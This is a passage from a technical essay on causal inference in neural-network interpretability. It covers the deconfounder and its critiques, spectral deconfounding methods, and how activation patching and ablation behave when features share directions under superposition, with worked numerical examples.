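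4. Fit an outcome model that includes both the activations and the substitute, such as $Y \approx \beta^\top a + \gamma^\top \hat z$. The coefficients $\beta$ are the estimated effects.

The check uses the fitted model to generate values for the held-out activations. The predictive score is the probability that these generated values are less likely under the model than the real ones. A good model scores around 0.5. A score near zero means that the real activations are very unlikely under the model, so it has missed some of their structure. Wang and Blei accept scores above 0.1, a threshold they call subjective.

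Suppose the components are independent of one another once $Z$ is fixed. Another hidden cause of two or more components would make those components correlated even with $Z$ fixed, so no such cause can exist. Adjusting for $Z$ should therefore control for every confounder that affects several components, even if $Z$ doesn't correspond to any one of those confounders.

A confounder that affects only one component doesn't make its activations correlate with those of other components, so Wang and Blei have to assume that the researcher has measured every such confounder. They also assume overlap, with $Z$ in place of the measured confounder.

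Correlations can also arise because one component feeds into another. If $A_2$ is $A_1$ plus noise, the only factor that makes them independent is $A_1$ or $A_2$ itself, which violates overlap. Wang and Blei therefore recommend applying the method to causes that don't affect one another. Heads within a single transformer layer meet this condition, but heads in different layers generally don't.

In one simulation, 5,000 people each had 100,000 genetic variants and a height that depended on the variants and on hidden confounders. The deconfounder estimated the variants' effects with only 17% less error than a regression without it.

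### A worked example

Suppose a shared factor $U$ with variance 1 drives $m$ components, so that $A_i = U + e_i$, where each $e_i$ has variance 0.25. The output is

$$Y = A_1 + 2U .$$

The true effect of $A_1$ is 1, and the other components are inert. If a researcher regresses $Y$ on $A_1$ alone, the coefficient is

$$\frac{\mathrm{cov}(A_1,Y)}{\mathrm{var}(A_1)} = \frac{1.25 + 2}{1.25} = 2.6 .$$

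Now suppose the researcher regresses $Y$ on all $m$ components but still ignores $U$. Ćevid, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2018), in *Spectral Deconfounding via Perturbed Sparse Linear Models*, give a general formula for the resulting bias. In this example, it is

$$b = 2\,\Sigma^{-1}\mathrm{cov}(A,U), \qquad \Sigma = \mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top + 0.25\,I, \qquad \mathrm{cov}(A,U) = \mathbf 1,$$

where $\mathbf 1$ is a column of $m$ ones. Multiplying gives $\Sigma\mathbf 1 = (m + 0.25)\,\mathbf 1$, so $\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf 1 = \mathbf 1/(m+0.25)$. Every component, inert or not, therefore receives the same spurious amount:

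$$b_i = \frac{2}{m+0.25} .$$

| Components in the regression | Coefficient of $A_1$ | Coefficient of each inert component | Sum of all spurious amounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.600 | – | 1.600 |
| 2 | 1.889 | 0.889 | 1.778 |
| 10 | 1.195 | 0.195 | 1.951 |
| 100 | 1.020 | 0.020 | 1.995 |

With 100 components, ordinary regression estimates the effect of $A_1$ almost correctly, even without a factor model. The other components are noisy measurements of $U$, and together they measure it well. But the confounding remains, spread across the coefficients. The last column approaches 2, the full effect of $U$. Using this regression to predict the effect of raising all 100 components by 1 would therefore give 2.995 instead of 1.

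The bias shrinks only because $U$ drives every component. If $U$ drove only $A_1$ and $A_2$, the coefficient of $A_1$ would stay at 1.889 no matter how many other components the researcher added. If $U$ drove only $A_1$, the coefficient would stay at 2.6.

In this example, the deconfounder's substitute for $U$ is $\hat z = \sum_i A_i/(m + 0.25)$. The error $U - \hat z$ is uncorrelated with every activation, so regressing $Y$ on $A_1$ and $\hat z$ gives coefficients of exactly 1 and 2, even with only two components.

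That regression works because it leaves out the inert components, but a researcher would not normally know which ones to leave out. With all $m$ components in the outcome model, $\hat z$ is an exact weighted sum of them, so infinitely many sets of coefficients fit equally well. A penalty on large coefficients, which Wang and Blei used in their simulation, selects one of these sets, but not necessarily the right one. In the example with ten components, the set with the smallest sum of squares gives $A_1$ a coefficient of 1.169, hardly better than the 1.195 from ordinary regression.

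Separating the factor's effect from the components' effects requires a further assumption. *Multiple Causes* (Wang and Blei, 2019) assumes that some of the causes, or some function of them, have no effect on the outcome. Under certain technical conditions, two causes with no effect are enough to identify the effect of each single cause, even if nobody knows which two they are. The result doesn't cover the joint effect of all the causes, for which Alexander D'Amour had published counterexamples.

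### Shrinking the shared directions

In the table's ten-component case, nine components have a coefficient of 0.195 and one has 1.195. A researcher who believes that most components are inert could instead estimate the effects by guessing that 0.195 is the bias and subtracting it. Spectral deconfounding, the method of Ćevid and colleagues, uses the same assumption without estimating any factors.

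The method starts with an $n \times m$ matrix $X$ that has the activations on one prompt in each row. Its singular value decomposition, $X = P\,\mathrm{diag}(d_1, d_2, \dots)\,Q^\top$, splits the activations into perpendicular patterns of variation, and the singular value $d_i$ is the size of pattern $i$. A factor that drives many components produces a very large singular value. The method replaces each $d_i$ by a new value $\tilde d_i$, which amounts to multiplying both $X$ and the outputs $Y$ by

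$$F = P\,\mathrm{diag}(\tilde d_1/d_1,\ \tilde d_2/d_2, \dots)\,P^\top .$$

The lasso then estimates the effects from the transformed data. This is a form of regression with a penalty on the absolute size of the coefficients, which sets small ones to exactly zero:

$$\hat\beta = \arg\min_\beta\ \tfrac1n\|FY - FX\beta\|_2^2 + \lambda\|\beta\|_1 .$$

Several existing methods differ only in the new singular values.

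| Transform | New singular value $\tilde d_i$ |
|---|---|
| Principal component adjustment | 0 for the $k$ largest, unchanged for the rest |
| Trim | $\min(d_i, \tau)$, where $\tau$ is the median singular value |
| Lava | $\sqrt{n\lambda_2 d_i^2/(n\lambda_2 + d_i^2)}$, for a chosen $\lambda_2$ |

In the example with ten components and unlimited data, the variance is 10.25 along the shared direction and 0.25 along each of the other nine. Trim reduces the largest variance to 0.25 as well. With a penalty of $\lambda = 0.098$, the lasso then subtracts 0.195 from every coefficient, which leaves 1 for $A_1$ and 0 for the rest. On the original data, the same penalty barely changes the coefficients, leaving 1.190 for $A_1$ and 0.190 for each of the others, because removing the inert components would make the predictions much worse along the shared direction. Without the transform, the researcher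 would need a penalty 41 times as large to get the same result.

This example uses the ideal penalty, which a researcher wouldn't know. Ćevid and colleagues warn that cross-validation, the usual way to choose a penalty, tends to pick one that is too small, because the biased coefficients predict the output better than the true ones.

They prove that when there are at least as many components as prompts, the lasso's error after a suitable transform shrinks as fast as it would without confounding. The proof assumes that each factor drives many components (dense confounding) and that only a few components affect the output (sparse effects). If the number of components is fixed, some bias remains no matter how many prompts the researcher adds, as in the table above.

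In simulations with 600 predictors, 200 observations and five real effects, Trim and Lava had much smaller errors than the plain lasso under hidden confounding, and about the same errors without it. Principal component adjustment also did well, but only when it removed the right number of components. Trim is more practical because it can be used without knowing the number of factors.

Sparse effects are the more doubtful assumption for a neural network. On the indirect-object task, for example, even the heads outside the known circuit together change the output noticeably. The assumption may be more realistic for a single layer's neurons or for SAE latents.

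Nava, Bühlmann and Sigrist (2026), in *Spectrally Deconfounded Gradient Boosting*, extend the method to nonlinear effects. Gradient boosting builds a prediction from many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors that remain after the previous ones. Their version fits each tree to $F^\top F r$ instead of the errors $r$. In the simplified linear version that they analyse, the fraction of pattern $i$ that the model has learned after $M$ steps with learning rate $\nu$ is

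$$1 - (1 - \nu w_i)^M, \qquad w_i = (\tilde d_i/d_i)^2 .$$

For the ten-component example, a Lava transform with $\lambda_2 = 0.25$ gives the shared direction a weight of 0.024 and the others a weight of 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.1, the fit after 50 steps is 92% complete along the other directions but only 11% complete along the shared one. After 2,000 steps, it is at least 99% complete along all of them and the confounding has returned, so the transform works only with early stopping.

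In their simulations, the method estimated the true function more accurately than ordinary boosting, though the advantage shrank as the hidden factors affected fewer variables. Their theoretical guarantee is harder to apply because it requires the true effect to lie almost entirely outside the shared directions. Even the worked example fails this condition, because $U$ accounts for 80% of the variance of $A_1$.

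### Separating direct links from shared causes

Correlated activations can come from a shared factor or from a direct link, where one component feeds another. The precision matrix $\Theta = \Sigma^{-1}$, the inverse of the covariance matrix, helps distinguish the two. If the activations are jointly normal, a zero in row $i$ and column $j$ means that components $i$ and $j$ are independent given all the other measured components. Without hidden factors, a network with few direct links has a precision matrix that is mostly zeros.

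A hidden factor fills in the zeros. In the worked example, where no component feeds another,

$$\Theta = 4I - \frac{4}{m+0.25}\,\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top .$$

The first term is the precision matrix the components would have if $U$ were fixed, and it correctly shows no links. The second has rank one and comes entirely from $U$. With ten components, its off-diagonal entries are all $-0.39$, so every pair appears weakly linked. If $A_1$ also feeds $A_2$, so that $A_2 = U + 0.5A_1 + e_2$, the first term has an entry of $-2$ for this pair, while the entries due to $U$ are still at most 0.39 in magnitude.

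Venkat Chandrasekaran and colleagues proposed in 2012 to recover both parts at once by writing $\Theta = S - L$, where $S$ is sparse and $L$ has low rank. A standard way to do this is to solve

$$\min_{S,\,L}\ -\log\det(S-L) + \mathrm{tr}\big(\hat\Sigma(S-L)\big) + \lambda_1\|S\|_1 + \lambda_2\,\mathrm{tr}(L),$$

where $\hat\Sigma$ is the observed covariance matrix, $S - L$ is positive definite and $L$ has no negative eigenvalues. The first two terms measure the fit to the data. The penalty on $S$ favours few direct links, and the penalty on $L$ favours few hidden factors.

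The separation again depends on dense confounding. If $U$ drove only two components, $L$ would have just a few nonzero entries and would look like a direct link between them. $S$ is not a causal graph, because it doesn't give the direction of a link and it connects two components that both affect a third, even if they don't affect each other.

*Efficient Differentiable Causal Discovery via Reliable Super-Structure Learning* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses the decomposition only to list possible links, which a slower method then searches for the causal graph. In tests with hidden confounders, this improved the F1 score, a measure of how accurately the method finds the true links, by 3.1% over an existing method and cut the running time by 77.4%. A transformer's architecture already determines which components can feed which, so there the decomposition would be more useful for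 finding which possible links carry much of the correlation.

### A test with known effects

Testing how well a substitute confounder works requires data where the true effects are known. Pölsterl and Wachinger (2020), in *Estimation of Causal Effects in the Presence of Unobserved Confounding*, made such data from brain scans of 11,800 people in the UK Biobank. They measured the volumes of 19 brain structures and simulated a yes-or-no outcome that depended on a few of the volumes, age and a second confounder that they hid from the factor models. They estimated the effects with five adjustments and repeated the simulation 1,000 times for each setting.

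The table shows the error in the estimated effects (root mean squared error, times 100) for three of the 15 settings. The first column compares the variance in the outcome due to the volumes with the variance due to the confounders.

| Volumes : confounders | No adjustment | Age only | Age and probabilistic PCA | Age and matrix factorisation | Age and the hidden confounder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
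| 10 : 1 | 20.1 | 19.4 | 17.4 | 18.0 | 17.9 |
| 1 : 1 | 25.8 | 25.4 | 24.0 | 23.7 | 23.3 |
| 1 : 10 | 34.3 | 34.2 | 33.8 | 33.7 | 32.8 |

Both factor models did better than adjusting for age alone in every setting. In the middle row, they achieved 72% and 83% of the improvement from adjusting for the real confounders. These shares were lowest, at 33% and 40%, when confounding was strongest. Even adjusting for the real confounders removed only about a tenth of the error in the middle row, so most of that error had other causes.

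In the first row, probabilistic PCA did better than adjusting for the real confounders, so some of its advantage there probably came from something other than removing confounding. The predictive check didn't help to choose between the two factor models. Both passed, with scores of 0.777 for probabilistic PCA and 0.269 for matrix factorisation, but probabilistic PCA was more accurate under weak confounding and matrix factorisation was more accurate under strong confounding.

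The test also favoured the method. Pölsterl and Wachinger created the hidden confounder by sorting people into four groups based on the first two principal components of the brain volumes. These components are the main patterns of shared variation, which a factor model is designed to find. A real confounder might affect the volumes much more weakly and still have a large effect on the outcome.

They also applied the method to 711 patients with signs of Alzheimer's disease. Adjusting for the substitute reversed the sign of the estimated effect of one brain structure, the accumbens, on cognitive decline. They consider the new sign more plausible, but nobody can check it by changing the volume of a patient's accumbens. In a neural network, a researcher could run the equivalent check by patching each component and comparing the measured effects with the deconfounder's estimates.

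## When an inferred factor can stand in for the confounder

Adjusting for a factor inferred from correlated activations removes confounding only if every confounder affects several components, the factor model is correct, the activations determine the factor, and every combination of activations is possible at every value of the factor. Statisticians argued over these conditions in 2019 and 2020, and the two sides ended up agreeing on more than their tone suggested.

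### Confounders of a single component

A factor model can't detect a confounder that affects only one component. Wang and Blei think such confounders are unlikely when there are 100,000 genetic variants, but they warn that their absence also depends on what the researcher records. A hidden cause probably affects many neurons in a brain, but it may affect only one of the few that a scientist measures.

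In a neural network, this condition is hard to believe even when the researcher records everything. The factor model treats variation unique to each component as noise, but the prompt determines that variation too. Suppose only one head in a layer responds to question marks. If question marks also affect the output through the skip connection, they confound only that head's effect.

### Uncorrelated components can share a cause

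The argument for the deconfounder was that a hidden cause of two or more components must make them correlated. Ogburn, Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2020) showed that this is false in *Counterexamples to "The Blessings of Multiple Causes" by Wang and Blei*. Their counterexample, restated for a network, has two components and prompts in four equally common languages, and the language affects the output only through a path that bypasses the components.

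| Language | $A_1$ | $A_2$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| French | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| German | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Spanish | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The language drives both components, but they are uncorrelated because each of the four combinations is equally common. A factor model therefore gives the researcher nothing to adjust for. The output is 1 when exactly one of the two components is active and 0 otherwise, so a researcher would conclude that they control it together, even though overwriting them would not change it.

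Wang and Blei (2020), in *Towards Clarifying the Theory of the Deconfounder*, replied that the counterexamples violate the deconfounder's assumptions, which they restated more strictly with an amendment from Imai and Jiang. Under the restated assumptions, the least informative variable that makes the components independent of one another must also remove all confounding of the components taken together, and the activations must determine its value. In the language example, the components are already independent, so this variable is a constant, and adjusting for a constant removes no confounding.

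Ogburn and colleagues accepted that the new assumptions are enough to control for confounding and called the resulting claim "unsurprising and uncontroversial". But the assumptions also concern the output, so a researcher can't verify them from the activations. A model with no factors would pass any predictive check in the language example. The check shows whether the factor explains how the components vary together, but not whether it contains the confounder.

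Similar methods do work in genetics. In their earlier *Comment on "Blessings of Multiple Causes"* (2019), Ogburn, Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen attribute this to ancestry, which leaves the same structure in every variant and in the outcome, so any large set of variants reveals that structure. On this account, the variants' independence given ancestry is a by-product, and a factor that made them independent without capturing ancestry would fail.

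### When the activations leave the factor uncertain

Even the right factor model may not determine the effects. In the earlier example with ten components, a shared factor $U$ drives all of them and the output is $Y = A_1 + 2U$. Now let $g$ be the strength with which $U$ affects the output around the components, so that the true value is $g = 2$. A rival model can use a different $g$ if it adds

$$\frac{2-g}{m+0.25}$$

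to the effect of each of the $m$ components and gives the output some noise of its own. The covariances stay the same for any $g$ between −2 and 2. (Beyond that range, the noise would need a negative variance.) If all the variables are normally distributed, no amount of data can distinguish the rows of this table:

| $g$ | Effect of $A_1$ | Effect of each other component | Effect of raising all ten by 1 |
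|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (true) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1.195 | 0.195 | 2.951 |
| −2 | 1.390 | 0.390 | 4.902 |

The middle row is ordinary regression, which assumes that $U$ has no effect of its own.

This is a version of a counterexample in *On Multi-Cause Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding* (D'Amour, 2019). In the paper's numerical illustration, the effects in the rival models range from the opposite sign to nearly twice the size of the true effects. Adding components does not help if each component's effect shrinks as their number grows, because the error shrinks at the same rate.

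The problem isn't limited to linear models. Suppose a hidden property $U$ holds for 30% of prompts. Among the prompts with a certain activation pattern $a$, it holds for half, and the model refuses half. A factor model can supply the 30% and the first half, and the output supplies the second. Neither shows whether the refused prompts are the ones with the property. Let $p$ be the share of these prompts that have the property and meet with a refusal, which can be anything from 0 to 0.5. Averaging over all prompts, the probability of refusal after setting the activations to $a$ is

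$$0.7\cdot\frac{0.5-p}{0.5} + 0.3\cdot\frac{p}{0.5} = 0.7 - 0.8\,p ,$$

so it could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7.

D'Amour simulated a case like this with six components and 15,000 data points. A weak penalty on one parameter, of the sort researchers routinely add to stabilise a fit, could move the estimate to arbitrary points within the range. He also proved that if the factor model is unique and the researcher assumes nothing about how the output depends on the components and the factor, the effect of setting all the components is identifiable only when there is no confounding.

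### When the activations determine the factor

When there are few factors and many components, the uncertainty about the factors shrinks toward zero. In the linear example with $m$ components, the variance of $U$ given the activations is $0.25/(m+0.25)$, which is 0.024 for ten components and 0.0025 for 100. But if the activations determine the factor exactly, overlap fails, because each value of the factor is then compatible with only some combinations of activations.

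If 100 components are each active with probability 0.8 on harmful prompts and 0.2 on harmless ones, the number of active components identifies the kind of prompt almost perfectly. For the same reason, a pattern with 80 active components almost never occurs on a harmless prompt, so the data don't show how the pattern would affect refusal on harmless prompts. If 70% of prompts are harmless, the probability of refusal after imposing the pattern on all prompts could lie anywhere in an interval of width 0.7.

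D'Amour proves that this happens whenever the activations determine the factor in the limit of many components. If $Z = f(A)$, the adjustment requires the expected output

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid A = a,\ Z = z]$$

for every pair $a$ and $z$, but only pairs with $z = f(a)$ ever occur. D'Amour (2019), in *Comment*, puts the dilemma in terms of roles. The components can't serve both as measurements of the factor and as the treatments whose effects the researcher wants. If they measure the factor badly, its link to the output stays open, and if they measure it perfectly, they never vary without it.

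Wang and Blei concede that such a factor violates overlap for the whole set of causes, so they say their theorems rest on further assumptions. Ogburn and colleagues think this violation invalidates two of the theorems, because no assumption about the shape of a function can give meaning to an average over cases where $A = 1$ and $A^2 = 10$.

That claim seems right about the formula but too strong about the effect. It is meaningful to ask what a model would do if someone imposed the 80-component pattern on a harmless prompt, and a researcher can extrapolate to that case under strong assumptions. For example, the researcher could assume that the output is a smooth function of the activations plus a constant for each value of the factor. Differences in output among prompts with the same factor value can then come only from the activations. In a network, the researcher can also run the missing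 case by patching.

### The effects that remain identifiable

Some effects can still be identified because they avoid the dilemma. In the table above, raising $A_1$ by 1 and lowering $A_2$ by 1 has an effect of exactly 1 in every row. This change keeps the sum of the activations, and therefore the inferred factor, the same. Wang and Blei's original paper contains a theorem covering such comparisons between activation patterns that imply the same factor value.

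The effects of small groups of components can survive too. With 100 components, the possible effects of $A_1$ run only from 1 to 1.04, while the effect of raising all 100 still runs from 1 to 4.99. If the remaining components determine the factor without help from the chosen group $C$, and every value of the group can occur alongside them, then

$$P(Y \mid do(A_C = a_C)) = \mathbb{E}\big[P(Y \mid A_C = a_C,\ A_{\text{rest}})\big].$$

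Here the group is the treatment, and the factor is inferred from the components outside it. The condition becomes harder to meet as the group grows, because fewer components are left to infer the factor from.

No factor appears on the right-hand side of this equation. D'Amour concludes that the factor model isn't essential for calculating these effects and is more interesting as a test of whether the formula applies. The test can show that the formula doesn't apply, but passing it is weak evidence that the formula does apply unless the test would probably have detected any remaining dependence between components. *Naïve regression requires weaker assumptions than factor models* (2020) argues that plain regression on the causes needs to assume less than the deconfounder does. The linear example fits this claim, because plain regression on 100 components already put the effect of $A_1$ at 1.020.

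Identifying more than this requires outside knowledge. *Identifying effects of multiple treatments in the presence of unmeasured confounding* (Miao, Hu and colleagues, 2020) describes two options. The first is to assume that at least half of the confounded treatments have no effect, without having to know which ones. In the linear example, only the true row satisfies this assumption, because any other value of $g$ gives nine of the ten components the same nonzero effect. The second is to use an auxiliary variable that has no causal link to the outcome. One such variable is enough when there is only one confounder.

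The activation of a second network that reads the same prompt is a candidate for the auxiliary variable, since it can't affect the first network's output. But because both networks read the whole prompt, their activations would remain related after adjusting for any one confounder, and these methods usually have to rule out such dependence.

Assumptions about the shape of the outcome model, such as linearity without interaction, can also make effects identifiable. D'Amour warns that we can't use the data to test the part of the assumption that makes them identifiable. As the sample grows, the confidence interval shrinks towards a single value even though other values fit the data just as well. He recommends a sensitivity analysis, which gives the range of effects compatible with the data. *Copula-based Sensitivity Analysis for Multi-Treatment Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding*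 (2021) develops one for several treatments.

A researcher can also change the estimand. *Discussion of "The Blessings of Multiple Causes" by Wang and Blei* (Imai and Jiang, 2019) suggests stochastic interventions, which draw the treatments from a chosen distribution instead of fixing them. Resample ablation is one such intervention because it draws prompts at random.

### When the factor is part of the mechanism

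When one component feeds another, adjusting for a factor can hide a real effect. Suppose an early head $A_0$ feeds ten later heads, $A_j = A_0 + e_j$, and the output is the average of the ten. Raising $A_0$ by 1 raises the output by 1. A factor computed from the ten later heads is proportional to their sum, so it predicts the output perfectly. If the regression includes this factor, the coefficient of $A_0$ is zero.

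Ogburn and colleagues objected that an inferred factor can absorb a mediator when causes affect one another, and gave neurons as an example. Wang and Blei replied that the mediator in their example isn't a function of the causes, so it doesn't meet the requirements for a substitute confounder.

Restricting the analysis to one layer avoids that problem, but it doesn't show whether the shared direction is a confounder or the mechanism itself. Suppose that in each of two networks, a factor $U$ drives ten heads in one layer, as in the linear example. In the first network, the output is the average of the heads plus independent variation with variance 0.1. In the second, the heads have no effect on the output, which is $1.025\,U$ plus independent variation with variance 0.074. The covariances among the heads and the output are the same in both networks, so if the variables are normally distributed,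 a researcher couldn't tell the networks apart without intervening.

If the ten heads jointly signal that a request is harmful, $U$ is the harmfulness of the request, and a safety researcher wants to know the heads' joint effect. Treating $U$ as a confounder could remove that effect from the estimate. One patched run that raises all ten heads by 1 would distinguish the two networks, because the output would rise by 1 in the first and stay unchanged in the second.

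A factor can also capture too much of the prompt. The full prompt satisfies the first two conditions because it contains every confounder and conditioning on it leaves no dependence between components. But conditioning on it also fixes the activations, so overlap fails completely. A useful factor has to keep whatever affects the output through paths that bypass the components, and discard enough of the rest for the activations to vary. Correlations between activations don't show which information to keep.

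### More shared features than units

Under superposition, the condition of few factors and many components can fail outright. If an activation is the sum $\sum_i x_i W_i$ of feature directions and the strengths $x_i$ are uncorrelated with variances $v_i$, its covariance matrix is

$$\Sigma = \sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i\, W_i W_i^\top .$$

Each feature is a shared factor, because it usually drives many units. But with $m$ units, $\Sigma$ has rank at most $m$, so it can't reveal $n > m$ separate factors.

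The pentagon from the toy models of superposition shows how completely the evidence can vanish. Five features of unit length share two units, at angles of 72 degrees. If they all have variance $v$, the sum is

$$\Sigma = \tfrac{5}{2}\,v\,I ,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The two units are uncorrelated, although four of the five features drive both of them when one feature lies along a unit's axis. A linear factor model would report that there are no shared factors.

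Confounding can still occur. Suppose the feature with direction $(0.309, 0.951)$ affects the output with strength 2 through a path that bypasses the units, and the units themselves have no effect. Regressing the output on the two units then gives them coefficients of 0.25 and 0.76. Principal component adjustment and the other spectral methods can't correct this, because the activations vary equally in every direction and none stands out as the shared one.

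A factor model with as many factors as units can fit any covariance matrix, but only if the factors explain all of the units' variation. The factors are then a rotated and rescaled copy of the activations, so adjusting for them leaves no variation from which to estimate the units' effects.

The features in real language models are unlikely to be as symmetrical as a pentagon. Some vary much more than others or are active on far more prompts, and a factor model could find those. Rare features are harder to find. A feature that is present with strength 1 on one prompt in 1,000 has a variance of about 0.001, so it contributes almost nothing to the covariance, even if it determines the output whenever it is present. Passing a predictive check on ordinary prompts would be little evidence that the factor model had captured such a feature. Covariances also don't capture the sparsity of features,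 which other methods use to separate them.

### What inference can add to intervention

No one appears to have published work applying the deconfounder to a language model's attention heads or neurons, though the search for such work was limited. The obvious explanation is that patching directly measures the causal effects that the deconfounder has to infer.

In an early study, *Causal Learning and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks via Autoencoded Activations*, Harradon, Druce and Ruttenberg (2018) combined inference and intervention. They noted that a network's structure and weights already form a causal model. They considered that model correct but useless as an explanation, because people learn little from hearing that a certain neuron caused a network to detect a pedestrian. They therefore trained autoencoders at several layers of image classifiers to compress the activations into a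 smaller set of concepts.

The training used two measures of error. One compared the reconstructed activations with the originals. The other, which had a much larger weight, compared the network's original classification with the one the rest of the network produced from the reconstruction. Harradon and colleagues then intervened on the network to learn how its inputs, the concepts and its outputs affect one another. They derived the concepts from correlated activations but estimated the effects by experiment, so their causal claims didn't depend on an inferred factor containing every confounder.

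Inferred factors could play a similar role for language models. They would probably be more useful for choosing groups of components than for shortlisting single ones, because gradients take little compute and already did better than observational scores in the tests by Guo and colleagues. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which form 487,344 groups of three, far too many to patch one by one. Heads that load strongly on the same factor are natural candidates for a joint test.

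Such tests might also help with redundant causes, which single ablations can miss. Heads that perform the same function should often be active together, so researchers could use a factor to choose which ones to ablate together. Moving several heads along their shared direction also keeps the activations closer to combinations that occur in ordinary runs than moving one head alone.

An inferred factor can also point to a confounder that nobody considered. If the prompts with the highest values of a factor are all legal documents, the researcher can write pairs of prompts that differ only in legal style and test whether the style matters.

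Finally, patching could test the deconfounder. A researcher could record the outputs of one layer's heads on many prompts and reduce each output to a number. They could then estimate the heads' effects with the deconfounder and with plain regression, and compare both sets of estimates with the results of exact interventions that measure the same average change. In theory, the estimates for single heads should improve as more heads share the factor, while those for the whole layer should stay unreliable.

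## What an intervention moves when features share directions

Patching measures the exact effect of overwriting a neuron or moving an activation along a direction. But researchers usually want to know the effect of a feature, such as one that represents French text. When features are in superposition, an edit aimed at one also changes others.

### The linear model of superposition

With the strengths of $n$ features in a vector $z$ and their directions as the columns $a_1, \dots, a_n$ of a matrix $A$, the activation in $d < n$ dimensions is again the weighted sum

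$$h = Az = \sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i\, a_i .$$

A later layer can read feature $i$ by taking the dot product of $h$ with $a_i$. If all directions have length 1, this readout is

$$a_i\cdot h = z_i + \sum_{j\neq i}(a_i\cdot a_j)\,z_j .$$

The first term is the feature's own strength, and the sum is interference from the other active features. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) call these signal and cross-talk in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*.

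An edit that adds a vector $\delta$ to the activation changes the readout of feature $i$ by $a_i\cdot\delta$. Raising one neuron's value therefore changes the readout of every feature whose direction has a nonzero entry at that neuron. If the directions of the other features span the space, no edit can change only the readout of feature 1, because $\delta$ would have to be perpendicular to all of those directions, and only the zero vector is.

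A neuron can respond to several features without superposition. Take two features with perpendicular directions, each at 45 degrees to the axes of two neurons. Both neurons respond to both features, but an edit along $a_1$ leaves the readout of feature 2 unchanged. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by the overlap between feature directions and not by how neurons respond. (They also require that some decoder can recover the features.)

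### Why training makes directions overlap

In their toy models, Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress feature strengths into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct them, by minimising

$$\big\|z - \mathrm{ReLU}(A^\top A z + b)\big\|^2 .$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so it can remove negative interference.

Shi and colleagues work through a case with one neuron. Two independent features each have strength 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, and the neuron stores $h = z_1 - z_2$. The network reconstructs feature 1 as $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ and feature 2 as $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$. This is correct unless both features are active, in which case they cancel and the network reconstructs both as 0. The expected squared error is therefore $2p^2$. If the network used the neuron for feature 1 alone and always reconstructed feature 2 as 0, the error would be $p$. Sharing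 the neuron gives a lower error whenever $p$ is below one half, and at $p = 0.05$ it reduces the error from 0.05 to 0.005.

Sharing helps the network, but a researcher who sets this neuron to zero erases both features. In the five-feature network of Elhage and colleagues, the four most important features formed two such opposite pairs at 80% sparsity, and the pentagon appeared at 90%. *Emergent phases of superposition* calls a state like the one at 80% partial, because the network represents more features than it has dimensions but still drops some.

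### Three directions in a plane

Toy networks also learn to store three features in two dimensions, with directions 120 degrees apart, so the dot product of any two directions is $-0.5$. Ablating direction 1 subtracts $(a_1\cdot h)\,a_1$ from the activation, which sets the readout of feature 1 to zero. In the table, active features have strength 1.

| Active features | Activation | Readouts of 1, 2 and 3 | Readouts after ablating direction 1 |
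|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $a_1$ | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 2 | $a_2$ | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 0.75, −0.75 |
| 1 and 2 | $a_1 + a_2$ | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0, 0.75, −0.75 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The ablation works as intended only when feature 1 is active alone. When only feature 2 is active, there is no feature 1 to remove, yet the ablation cuts the readout of feature 2 from 1 to 0.75. A ReLU on the readouts would hide the negative interference, but it wouldn't prevent this loss.

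When features 1 and 2 are both active, the activation contains all of $a_1$, but the readout of feature 1 is only 0.5. The ablation therefore removes only half of feature 1's value and raises the readout of feature 2 from 0.5 to 0.75. When all three features are equally active, they cancel, so the ablation does nothing, even though feature 1 is present at full strength.

The middle two rows end at the same activation, $a_2 + \tfrac12 a_1$. The ablation has erased the difference between prompts with and without feature 1. But the result lies halfway between the two original activations, so it isn't what the network would compute if feature 1 were absent. Subtracting $z_1 a_1$ would give exactly that, but it requires the true strength $z_1$, which the readout mixes with interference. (Sparsity can make it possible to recover the strengths.)

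The measured effect of an ablation therefore depends on which features appear in the prompts. Let the output be $y = w\cdot h$, and let $\mu_i$ be the average strength of feature $i$ over the prompt set. Ablating direction 1 changes the output on average by

$$-(w\cdot a_1)\left(\mu_1 - \tfrac12\mu_2 - \tfrac12\mu_3\right).$$

If $w = a_1$, the effect is −1 on prompts with only feature 1 and +0.5 on prompts with only feature 2. The average effect is zero on a prompt set with twice as many of the second kind as the first, even though the network and the intervention are the same.

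### Interference among many features

Real networks have far more dimensions, so two directions usually overlap much less. For random directions of length 1, the dot product has a mean of 0 and a variance of $1/d$. If $k$ other features are active at strength 1, the variances add up, and the interference in a readout has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{k/d} .$$

With 1,000 dimensions and 10 active features, the standard deviation of the interference is 0.1. A later layer can distinguish a feature with strength 1 from an absent one by ignoring small readouts. With 1,000 active features, the standard deviation is 1, so the interference is as large as the signal. The total number of features doesn't affect this standard deviation, which is why sparsity matters so much.

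A network can't do much better than random directions if any features may occur together. Shi and colleagues give a lower bound on the sum of the squared dot products over all ordered pairs of different directions:

$$\sum_{i\neq j}(a_i\cdot a_j)^2 \;\ge\; \frac{n(n-d)}{d} .$$

For 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, the average squared dot product is at least 0.0009, compared with 0.001 for random directions. With 10 active features, the best arrangement would reduce the standard deviation only from 0.100 to about 0.095. But this average weights every pair of features equally, so a network could do better by giving overlapping directions to features that rarely occur together.

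The same overlaps determine the side effects of an edit. In 1,000 dimensions, a push of 1 along a feature's direction typically changes every other readout by about 0.03, which may well be too small to affect later layers. A push of 30 changes each readout by about 1, as much as if that readout's own feature had appeared or disappeared. Strong steering could therefore affect many unrelated features, even if their directions are almost perpendicular to the steered one.

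### Fat-handed interventions

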